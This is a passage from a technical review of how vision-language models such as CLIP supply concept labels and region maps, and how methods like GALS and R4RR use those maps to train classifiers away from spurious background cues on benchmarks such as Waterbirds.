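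| SemanticLens | 0.80 |
| Correlation | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.015 |

Linear regression, the method behind Text-to-Concept, almost completely failed here. A lack of data does not explain the failure, because regression did well with 10,000 sequences and got worse with more. Success with CLIP therefore does not guarantee that the same kind of map will work between two language models.

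The other half of the evaluation tested whether the translated directions affect what a model writes. The researchers added a multiple of the vector of cosines to the model's activations and rescaled the result to the activations' original length. A language model then judged whether the new text expressed the concept. At one layer of Llama, steering closed 43% of the gap between the usual share of texts expressing the concept and 100%, compared with 3% for random directions. Steering several layers at once closed 85%.

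Those figures use the best steering strength for each concept, and they measure whether the concept appears, not whether the text makes sense. In one example, steering a joke towards "Reddit comments" produced repeated complaints about not understanding the joke. The test covered only ten concepts. It shows that the directions can influence the model, which cosine similarity alone cannot show, but not that the model relies on them without steering. The alignment also doesn't check the atlas's labels, so a wrong description would carry over to every model aligned with the atlas.

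## Errors in the labels and regions that vision-language models supply

CLIP can replace a human annotator in naming a unit, supplying the target for a concept vector or outlining a region. Its labels cost almost nothing, but some are wrong. Suppose a photo shows a yellow bird with a black bill swimming on a pond. CLIP may make an error of presence, scoring "webbed feet" as present although the feet are under water, because birds on ponds usually have them. It may make an error of binding, giving "yellow bill" a high score because most of the bird is yellow. It may also make an error of place, scoring "black bill" correctly while the map for that phrase highlights the water.

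### Concepts scored as present because of their context

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, the CHILI paper, tests CLIP for errors of presence. It picks pairs of classes and, for each pair, a part that only one of them has. It then compares CLIP's average score for that part on three sets of images. The failure rate is how often the images without the part score higher than the images with it.

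| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

CLIP's score falls when the class changes but barely changes when the part is missing. For birds, CLIP did no better than chance. Framing may explain part of the failure, because the photos without the part were more often close-ups, which can raise the score.

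CHILI tries to separate the part from its context. It starts from the sum described earlier, in which every attention head contributes to CLIP's score at every patch. A median filter first removes isolated patches with extreme values, because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image there. CHILI then compares each head's map with hand-drawn outlines of concepts and gives the head the weight

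$$w_h = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - e^{-\alpha\, \mathrm{IoU}_h}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{IoU}_h$ is the overlap between map and outline and $\alpha$ is a constant. The object score adds up the heads' contributions multiplied by $w_h$. The context score uses $1 - w_h$ instead.

When $\alpha = 5$, a head that follows beaks with an overlap of 0.5 has a weight of 0.92, and one that follows ponds with an overlap of 0.05 has a weight of 0.22.

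| Photo | Beak head | Pond head | Full score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak visible | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Beak hidden | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2.7 |

The object score distinguishes the two photos, but the full score doesn't. In real heads, concepts are less clearly separated. On the same test as before, the object score detected the visible part with an AUC of 0.59 for monuments, 0.60 for ImageNet and 0.53 for birds, compared with 0.55, 0.50 and 0.49 for the full score. Guessing gives 0.5. The gain is small partly because each head has one weight for all images, so CHILI can't split a head that responds to both beaks and ponds. The method also needs outlines of concepts in the training images, a kind of labelling that CLIP was supposed to replace.

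The researchers then built *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that first score named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Replacing CLIP's full score with the object score lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that context can be removed with little loss of accuracy. But the AUC for birds was 0.53, so the small drop could equally mean that most of the context is still there.

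### Colours assigned to the wrong part

Many bird concepts combine a colour with a part, so CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photos covering 200 species and 312 attributes, is a good test of binding, meaning whether a model matches each colour to the right part. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts as well. For one photo, the five highest-scoring concepts were an orange bill, upper tail, throat, breast and forehead. CLIP's concept accuracy on CUB was only 24.4%, yet a linear classifier using only CLIP's concept scores classified the species correctly 75.8% of the time.

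Their remedy adds a small learned correction to CLIP's score for each concept $j$:

$$c_j(x) = g(x) \cdot t_j + \mathrm{LN}(p(x)) \cdot w_j$$

Here $g(x)$ and $t_j$ are CLIP's image and text vectors, $p(x)$ is the average of the image's patch vectors, LN rescales it, and $w_j$ is the learned part. The training loss has three terms. The first rewards correct species predictions, and the second pulls the scores towards human concept labels for the images that have them. The third, a contrastive term, makes concept scores more alike for two images from the same class and less alike for images from different classes, which extends the information in the few human labels to unlabelled images.

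| Dataset | Human concept labels used | Concept accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 30% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| RIVAL (objects and animals) | 0.1% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 49.0% | 81.1% |

The average gain is 29.95 points. The largest gain, on CUB, required nearly a third of the dataset's labels, so "few labels" describes the other two datasets better. For the photo with the orange bird, the top concepts now included a black wing and a black nape.

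The contrastive term treats photos of one species as showing the same concepts, which is wrong when males and females differ or when a part is out of view. Human labels can have the same problem. Most concept bottleneck research uses a version of CUB that gives every photo of a species the same 112 labels, set by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these agree with the original photo-by-photo labels in only about 82% of cases. A model that scores well above 82% on the species-level labels must therefore be predicting traits typical of the species but not visible in the photo. The photo-by-photo labels also contain errors, since a single crowd worker annotated each image.

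In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from expert labels, and that accurate class predictions don't guarantee good concepts. In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) collected expert labels for a small part of each dataset and used a Gaussian process to predict the rest. This statistical method predicts an image's label from labelled images with similar vectors. It estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which helps to choose what to label next. The table gives F1 scores on CUB.

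| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Species |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| CLIP scores, learned by a second network | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Grounding DINO, which draws boxes from text | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Experts, 7% of training images | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| The same 7%, spread through CLIP's vectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same 7%, spread through DINO's vectors | 0.89 | 0.88 |
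| Experts, all training images | 0.86 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the concept scores had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, but the species predictions were fairly good. In the sixth row, all the naming comes from the experts because DINO is trained without text, and with 112 concepts their labels are probably the species-level ones. A model that recognises the species would then get the concepts right without detecting the parts. Results on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated objects, are better evidence for the method because this shortcut is less available there. Expert labels for 0.7% of the images raised the concept F1 on Shapes3d to 0.91, from at most 0.57 with vision-language labels.

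### Whether CLIP lacks the information or loses it

If the vector for a scene were the sum of the vectors for its concepts, "an orange square and a blue triangle" would have the same vector as "a blue square and an orange triangle", because both sums contain the same four terms. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) derives a similar result from conditions on how CLIP's space should arrange objects and attributes. In practice, which attribute belongs to which object has almost no effect on how CLIP matches images to captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP an image, the right caption and a caption with the colours or other attributes swapped. On three synthetic datasets, it chose the right caption 50% to 58% of the time.

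Each encoder's output nevertheless contained the pairing of attributes with objects. Linear classifiers trained on the image vectors alone recovered a given object's attribute with at least 95% accuracy in two-object scenes, but only about 60% in crowded ones. A linear map applied to the text vectors, trained with swapped captions as negative examples, raised caption-matching accuracy to 94–97%. The gains were smaller on real photos, where accuracy on one benchmark of swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%.

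Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for whole objects, but the way an object's vector depends on its colour and shape differs from one combination to the next. The image and text encoders therefore share no rule for combinations they have not seen. The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch, and these did learn such a rule once the training scenes covered enough combinations. The rule involved multiplying concepts, which helps to distinguish scenes that pair the same colours and shapes differently. For example, if orange is 1, blue is 2, square is 3 and triangle is 5, adding gives 11 both for an orange square with a blue triangle and for a blue square with an orange triangle. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the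 first scene and 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 for the second.

Existing models still make these errors systematically. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports tests of CLIP on simple images of an object against a background. CLIP named the background's colour correctly in 70% to 99% of cases, except when the background was black, white or grey and the object was coloured. Accuracy then fell to 5%, and CLIP gave the object's colour instead. A black bill on a yellow bird is a similar case, since a black region sits next to a coloured one.

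Newer models that generate text have the problem to a lesser degree. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them 9,580 questions about photos with several objects of one kind, such as a row of cars. The models gave an answer that belonged to another of these objects on 5.8% (Gemini-3.5-Flash) to 34.0% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of questions. For every model, at least three quarters of these wrong answers belonged to the object right next to the correct one. The test covers whole objects and their colours, so rates for parts of a single bird may differ.

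### Turning a phrase into a region

A concept score can be right for the whole image even when the evidence for it lies in the wrong place. Saralajew and colleagues built a network that computes each concept score from one small patch, so that they could trace its source. After training on species-level labels, the network used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) reports that a different bird classifier's attention pointed to the right part 8.0% of the time without labelled part locations and 70.4% with them. Even with attention in the right place, the concepts could still disagree with the labels. For one blue bird, the attention was on the plumage and the top six concepts all described parts of it as blue, but CUB's labels give those parts another colour. The paper attributes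 the disagreement to the labels or the colour vocabulary rather than to misplaced attention.

The simplest pipeline is the one that Petryk and colleagues used, Grad-CAM on CLIP's similarity score. A difficulty is that the context also raises this score. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) therefore adds phrases for likely backgrounds and applies Grad-CAM to the probability of the target phrase instead of its raw score. With two phrases, "bird" with score $y_1$ and "water" with score $y_2$, the gradient of the probability $s_1$ of "bird" is

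$$\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial A} = s_1(1 - s_1)\left(\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial A}\right)$$

Suppose one channel responds to feathers and another to ripples.

| Channel | Gradient for "bird" | Gradient for "water" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ripples | 1 | 3 | −2 |

With no second phrase, both channels have positive weights and the map for "bird" covers the pond. Adding "water" as the second phrase gives the ripple channel a negative weight, so the ReLU removes the ripples from the map, but someone has to think of adding it.

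Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. WeCLIP, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Frozen CLIP*, refines them while training a small decoder to outline objects. The decoder's features show which patches resemble one another. WeCLIP uses them to pick the more reliable of CLIP's own attention maps and combines these into a matrix $R$, whose entries say how strongly two patches belong together. The refined map is

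$$M' = \left(\frac{R + R^\top}{2}\right)^{\alpha} M$$

where $M$ is the Grad-CAM map as a list of patch scores and the exponent $\alpha$ controls how far they spread. A map that covered only the bird's head can in this way grow to cover its body. The refined map then serves as the decoder's training target, so both improve together. WeCLIP+, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen CLIP-DINO*, adds DINO's features to the process. The average intersection over union rose from 77.2% to 83.9% on VOC 2012, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and from 47.1% to 56.3% on COCO, which has 80. These figures are for whole objects. And since the formula only spreads scores between related patches, a map that starts on the water will tend to grow across the water.

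Another pipeline first draws a box and then traces the object inside it. Grounding DINO, a detector that combines image and text features, returns labelled boxes. It is unrelated to the DINO vision model. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) explains that Grounding DINO can be prompted with a class name or a description that includes location, shape or colour. *Grounded SAM* (2024) passes the boxes to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object. The outlines are much sharper than a heatmap, but if the box is around the wrong object, SAM will outline that object just as sharply. The boxes are also less reliable on specialised images. In the comparison by Debole and colleagues, concept labels from Grounding DINO did well on birds but led to an AUC of 0.50 on skin lesions, the same as guessing.

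SAM 3, a single model that Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase and outlines all matching objects. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) excludes complex descriptions as prompts and recommends further training for niche domains. *SAM3-I* (2025) extends the model to longer instructions.

| Pipeline | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on CLIP | A phrase and background phrases | Coarse maps that include unlisted context |
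| WeCLIP+ | Class names for each training image, background phrases and a trained decoder | Can spread a wrong starting region |
| Grounding DINO with SAM | A phrase or description | Sharp outlines of the wrong thing, weak on specialised images |
| SAM 3 | A short noun phrase | Descriptions with several conditions, niche domains |

### Prompts and concept lists

The wording of a prompt can change the region a model supplies, though not always as intended. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared CLIP's maps with the outlines of the objects described in the prompt. Colour words helped CLIP find the right object more than other attributes did. Location words had no effect, so "left object" gave much the same map as "object".

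Background prompts can also contain knowledge that the method appears not to need. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) used WeCLIP+ to make teacher maps for handwritten digits. In one dataset, a grey patch near the edge of each image gave away the digit. The target prompt was "digit", and the background prompts included "corner", "patch", "box" and "corner patch". Nobody drew any regions by hand, but someone had to know about the patch to write these prompts, so there would be no such prompt for a shortcut that no one had noticed.

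Lists of concepts have the same limit, because a method that picks the best phrase from a list can't pick one that is missing. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses lists that GPT-3 wrote from the class names, with 370 concepts for CUB and 4,751 for ImageNet. It merges the shorter lists with the ImageNet list to cover more concepts. But a language model that sees only the class name "safe" is unlikely to suggest the watermark that Achtibat and colleagues found. Filtering the list, as Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning does, can remove bad phrases but can't add missing ones.

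A list can also be too short to tell classes apart. Selvaraj and colleagues found that the concept scores, and even the human labels, were nearly identical for California gulls and Western gulls. Their classifier got 27 of 30 California gulls wrong. After they added 128 phrases for the gulls and two similar species of tern, it got 14 wrong. They chose these species by looking at errors on the test images, so the improvement on new photos may be smaller.

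### Random and systematic errors

Whether training removes label errors or copies them depends on their pattern. Suppose a network learns to detect yellow bills from labels $t$ with a squared-error loss. The best it can do is to predict the average label for images like the one it sees. If an annotator flips each label with probability $\eta$, whatever the image shows, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid x] = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,y$$

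where $y$ is 1 if the bill is yellow and 0 if it is not. With $\eta = 0.2$, the network learns to output 0.8 for yellow bills and 0.2 for others. A cut-off at 0.5 then gives the right answer every time, even though a fifth of the labels were wrong. With real, finite data the result is less perfect, but more images help.

Suppose CLIP labels 90% of yellow birds with black bills as having yellow bills. The average yellow-bill label for these birds is then 0.9, so the network learns the mistake, and training on more images reinforces it.

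Errors of presence, binding and place seem to be systematic. They follow the usual context, the dominant colour or the neighbouring object, which a network can see and learn from. Zhang and colleagues say they refine WeCLIP's maps during training because a frozen CLIP repeats the same errors and the decoder can't correct them. Researchers can measure how much error training tolerates by deliberately corrupting teacher maps, but random corruption reveals little about the effect of errors that follow the image content.

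Yang and colleagues suggest using several teachers to reduce the bias of any one model. This reduces bias only to the extent that the teachers make different mistakes. All seven models that Xu and colleagues tested tended to confuse neighbouring objects, so agreement between two vision-language models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who has looked at the photo.

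## Training a classifier to use the region that a text prompt names

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still rely on the wrong part of the image. Suppose every waterbird in the training photos is on water and every landbird is on land. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let $g$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let the classifier predict "waterbird" whenever the score $w_1 b + w_2 g$ is positive. In the training photos $b$ and $g$ are always equal, so only the sum of the weights matters, and the weights (3, 0) and (1, 2) fit equally well. But for a waterbird on land, the first pair gives a score of 3 and the second gives −1, so the second misclassifies the bird. The background is a *spurious correlation*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

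An extra term in the loss can break the tie. If training also penalises the score's sensitivity to the background, here $w_2^2$, the first pair costs nothing extra and the second costs 4. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied this idea to neural networks. A person marks the irrelevant pixels of each image, and the loss penalises the input gradient there:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2$$

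The first term is the usual classification loss, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The full loss also has a small penalty on the network's weights. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places rather than enlarge them in relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

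The researchers tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on this test. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

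The penalty does not always need a mask for every image. In one test, two different rules could classify a set of tiny coloured images, and the network always learned the same one. Marking that rule's pixels made the network switch to the other. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. Someone still has to draw the masks, and $\lambda$ is hard to choose. The usual choice is the value with the highest accuracy on held-out images, but if those contain the same misleading cue, the best value may appear to be zero. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size.

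### CLIP in place of the annotator

GALS, the method that Petryk and colleagues built on this penalty, uses CLIP to supply the mask. Its name stands for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. For bird photos, the researchers used the prompts "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", applied Grad-CAM to CLIP's similarity score for each, and averaged the two maps. They scaled the result to values between 0 and 1 and enlarged it to the size of the image. With this teacher map $T_i$ for image $i$, the loss is

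$$L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( -\log \hat{y}_i + \lambda \sum_p \Big| (1 - T_{i,p})\, \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_{i,p}} \Big| \Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the batch, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability of the correct class, $y_i$ is the classifier's output and $p$ runs over the pixels. A pixel with a teacher value of 0.9 carries a tenth of the full penalty, and a pixel with a value of 0 carries all of it. The mask is soft because CLIP's map is only an estimate of what is relevant. The classifier no longer needs CLIP once training is over.

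The prompt is "bird" rather than "waterbird", so it specifies where the classifier should find evidence but not which traits separate the classes. This suits CLIP, which can usually locate a bird but is poor at telling these two classes apart.

The main test is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of CUB photos and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In one version, 95% of the training images have the expected background, and in the other, all do. The table shows how Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, divided the images.

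| Group | Training, 95% version | Training, 100% version | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,684 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,111 | 642 |

Average accuracy can hide a reliance on the background, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, usually waterbirds on land. On the 100% version, Petryk and colleagues found that GALS beat the next best method, the Attention Branch Network (ABN), by about 15 percentage points on this measure. ABN learns its own attention map without outside guidance. On the 95% version, GALS led by about 3 points over a method that gives the rarer class more weight.

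They also kept the 100% training set but changed the prompts to phrases such as "landscape" and "outdoor scene", and tested whether the classifier could tell land from water. Worst-group accuracy on this task was about 7 points higher than with ordinary training. Since the images and labels were the same, this is good evidence that the prompt itself affects what the classifier learns.

GALS did less well when CLIP's map missed the object, because the penalty then didn't apply to the distracting region. GALS also requires the misleading cue and the real evidence to be in different pixels. If a classifier estimates people's ages and the training data link age with race, both kinds of evidence are in the face, so no region separates them.

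### Scoring where the evidence lies

Petryk and colleagues also checked the classifiers' attribution maps with the Pointing Game. A map counts as a hit if its highest value falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, and the score is the share of maps that are hits. They made the maps with RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the class score changes. GALS beat the other methods by 9.4 points on the 95% version of Waterbirds and by 12.8 on the 100% version.

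Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAMAL* that the Pointing Game score depends only on where a map's peak falls. For example, a 2×2 map with 1.0 on the bird and 0.9 on each of three water cells scores a hit because its peak is on the bird, even though only 27% of the map's total (1.0 of 3.7) lies there.

The energy-based Pointing Game measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) turned this measure into a training loss that maximises the share inside a hand-drawn box. Some other losses push the classifier to spread its evidence evenly over the whole box, including any background in the corners. The energy loss doesn't specify where in the box the evidence should be, and it tolerated boxes up to 50% too large.

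Their results also show how much a little human labelling can help. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, using boxes for a random 1% of the training images (about 48) raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. The researchers used B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for GALS. Still, drawing a few dozen boxes takes little time, so CLIP's maps need to be compared with that option as well as with full annotation.

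On ordinary photo collections, where the training and test images came from the same source, Rao and colleagues found that better-placed attribution maps usually came with some loss of accuracy. The background is a useful cue as long as it keeps its usual relation to the object, so this kind of guidance helps mainly when that relation changes.

### Other masks and other penalties

Later methods changed how the mask is made or what the loss penalises. Because many texts can describe an image and many images can fit a text, *PARIC* (Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that turns each of CLIP's vectors into a probability distribution. It draws 50 samples from the distributions, makes a Grad-CAM map from each, and uses the mean or median map as the teacher map in a GALS-like loss.

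PARIC improved very little on GALS. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, GALS scored 96.7%, while PARIC scored 96.7% with the mean map and 96.8% with the median map. The standard deviations were 0.5 points or more. Nautiyal and colleagues report accuracy for each class but not for the worst group. Their figures are also surprisingly high, since GALS averaged 73.3% over the four groups when Yang reran it with the same type of CLIP encoder. The two evaluations probably differ in how many test images go against the correlation.

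Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, work in the opposite direction. They begin with the regions that the classifier already uses and have a vision-language model judge them. The method has four steps:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions.
2. Compute an attribution map for each and group the positive values into a few clusters.
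3. Give GPT-4o the image, the clusters and a short description of the class written by a person, and have it decide whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Use the clusters judged irrelevant as the mask $A$ in the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

In one example, a classifier of knee X-rays relied on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. GALS needs a prompt that names the right region in advance. Here, a person describes what matters for the diagnosis, and the method can reveal the tag even if nobody had thought of it. The method still depends on the vision-language model's output, and the attribution map must include the shortcut.

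Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, apply teacher maps to driving and robotics, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions from video. A vision-language model lists the objects that matter for the task, and Grounding DINO finds them in each frame. The map $g$ has a smooth peak around each object, and fainter peaks where the objects were in recent frames. The loss for a frame $o$ with expert action $a$ is

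$$L = L_{\text{copy}}(o, a) + \lambda \left\| (1 - g) \odot \psi(o)^2 \right\|$$

where $L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's, $\psi(o)$ contains the activations of the last convolutional layer, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. Penalising activations is simpler than penalising attributions because it needs no extra gradient. But it suppresses all activity outside the map, including activity that has no effect on the action.

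In a driving simulator, the average score on routes outside the training data rose from 12.2 to 30.2 out of 100. Gong and colleagues also trained a robot arm to lift a carrot with irrelevant objects in the background. In a small test of ten attempts each, the arm succeeded seven times with the penalty and once without it.

### R4RR: matching the classifier's map to the teacher's

Yang's undergraduate honours thesis, submitted to Brown University in May 2026, presents R4RR (Right for the Right Regions), which replaces the penalty on input gradients with a direct comparison of two maps. The thesis covers three controlled benchmarks, and other groups have yet to test its results more widely.

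The teacher maps come from WeCLIP+, which refines CLIP's Grad-CAM maps using DINO's features. Yang keeps the prompt template from the WeCLIP line of work, which produces prompts such as "a clean origami of bird", because earlier researchers had found that this odd wording gave better regions. Background prompts name likely distractions, such as shoreline and vegetation. Yang shrinks the teacher map to the grid of the classifier's last convolutional layer and divides each value by their sum, which gives a probability distribution $P$ over the grid cells.

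The classifier's own attribution map, or *evidence map*, goes through four steps:

1. Compute the CAM map for the correct class.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Scale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Call the result $E$.
4. Turn it into a distribution with a softmax, $Q_j = e^{E_j} / \sum_i e^{E_i}$, where $i$ and $j$ run over the cells.

The loss adds the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions to the classification loss:

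$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. If the teacher puts all its mass in the top left cell of a 2×2 grid, the divergence is $-\log Q$ for that cell.

| Scaled evidence map | $Q$ at top left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
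| 1 at top left, 0 elsewhere | 0.475 | 0.744 |
| 1 at top left, 0.5 in one other cell, 0 in the rest | 0.427 | 0.851 |
| No evidence in any cell | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 1 in one of the other cells, 0 elsewhere | 0.175 | 1.744 |

Even a perfect peak has a divergence of 0.744. After step 3 all values lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax gives the top left cell at most $e/(e+3)$, or 47.5%, and the divergence cannot reach zero. On the 7×7 grid of a ResNet-50, the divergence is 2.93 for the perfect peak and 3.93 for the misplaced one, and the gap is again exactly 1.

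This may help explain why $\lambda$ had to be so large. Tuning on the 100% version of Waterbirds gave 496, close to the search's upper limit of 500. With that weight, moving the peak from the right cell to a wrong one adds 496 to the loss, whereas guessing between the two classes adds only 0.69.

The scaling also discards the total amount of evidence, so a faint map and a strong map with the same pattern have the same divergence. Because step 1 uses only the correct class and step 2 drops negative values, the loss does not stop a classifier from counting water as evidence *against* "landbird". Hesse and colleagues found the same kind of gap with their coloured patches.

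### From alignment first to classification first

R4RR developed from *Learning to Look*, in which Yang and colleagues also compared CAM maps with WeCLIP+ maps. They first trained the network to match the teacher's maps, then added the classification loss. They also used the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, which weights each cell by the classifier's evidence. The penalty is therefore highest where the classifier has evidence and the teacher has almost none. $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ weights each cell by the teacher's mass, so the penalty is highest where the classifier misses part of the teacher's region.

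On Decoy MNIST, the earlier method reached 96.2%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary training and 99.0% for the gradient penalty with human masks. On ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in the test, the gradient penalty scored 0.1%, no better than ordinary training. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so masking the background can't separate them. Because Yang and colleagues knew that colour was the problem, they could reduce each teacher map to a thin band around the digit's edge to emphasise its shape, which raised the score to 64.9%.

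R4RR reverses the order of training. The network first learns to classify with the ordinary loss. Then Yang resets the optimiser, changes the learning rate and adds the alignment term. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, the second phase began at epoch 73 of 200. The order made a large difference to worst-group accuracy:

| Schedule | Waterbirds, 95% version | Waterbirds, 100% version |
|---|---|---|
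| Alignment first | 67.6% | 44.6% |
| Both losses from the start | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Classification first | 87.1% | 84.8% |

Yang's explanation is that the first phase builds a stable set of features, which alignment can then steer away from the background. This is plausible, but the thesis does not test it directly. Starting the second phase ten epochs earlier or later changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points. But the best starting point varies with the data. On a set of food photos, tuning put it at epoch 2 of 150.

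### Results on Waterbirds and two other benchmarks

The table compares R4RR with other ways of training a ResNet-50. The first two columns of numbers give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives the Pointing Game score, which is based here on CAM maps.

| Training method | Worst group, 95% version | Worst group, 100% version | Pointing Game, 100% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% | 40.3% | 46.5% |
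| More weight on the rarer class | 70.8% | 32.9% | 59.3% |
| ABN | 62.9% | 34.6% | 6.5% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| GALS | 76.0% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 84.8% | 74.7% |

R4RR's lead on the 100% version is far larger than the variation between runs, which was 1.0 point for R4RR and 5.5 for GALS. The GALS result is also generous, because Yang tuned four versions and reported the best, which used a transformer version of CLIP. The original version, with a ResNet as CLIP's image encoder, reached 38.1%, slightly less than ordinary training. CLIP itself, used as a classifier without any training on these images, scored 43.8%, much worse than the classifier it helped to train.

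On the 95% version, the best method was Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which uses no regions. It trains a network normally, then retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to the images that the network got wrong. Those include many of the 240 training images that go against the correlation. The 100% version has no such images, and AFR does no better there than ordinary training. If a dataset contains even a small share of counterexamples, reweighting is simpler than alignment and may work better.

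The Pointing Game scores do not track accuracy closely. GALS and the method that gives more weight to the rarer class both score 59.3%, but their worst-group accuracies are 24 points apart. R4RR has an advantage on this measure because it trains the CAM map that the measure evaluates. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a better-placed map means that the classifier makes its predictions differently.

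R4RR's other results were more mixed. On DecoyMNIST, its accuracy averaged 96.6% over the ten digits and was 95.8% on the worst digit, compared with 73.2% and 26.9% for GALS. On RedMeat, a set of photos of five meat dishes with noisy training labels, R4RR had the highest accuracy on the worst class, with 60.9% against 58.2% for AFR and 57.0% for GALS. That lead is uncertain because R4RR's results varied by 3.4 points between runs. A linear classifier on CLIP's image features had a higher average accuracy than R4RR, 76.6% against 73.2%.

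The setup gave the methods some help that they would not have in practice. For Waterbirds, Yang tuned most of them with 50 trials each on validation images in which half the birds of each class have the unexpected background. Even the 100% version used such validation images, although none of its training images have the unexpected background. Someone with a fully biased dataset would have no such images unless they already suspected the background and collected some. DecoyMNIST had no suitable validation set, so Yang reused the settings from Waterbirds, and the good result on DecoyMNIST suggests that the settings can transfer. The methods also had help from the background prompts, which name the source of the shortcut in both datasets.

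### Better maps or a better loss

GALS and R4RR differ in both their teacher maps and how they train on them. Yang separated the effects of these differences by swapping the parts between the two methods and retuning each combination. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and worst-class accuracy for RedMeat.

| Loss and schedule | Teacher maps | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | RedMeat |
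|---|---|---|---|---|
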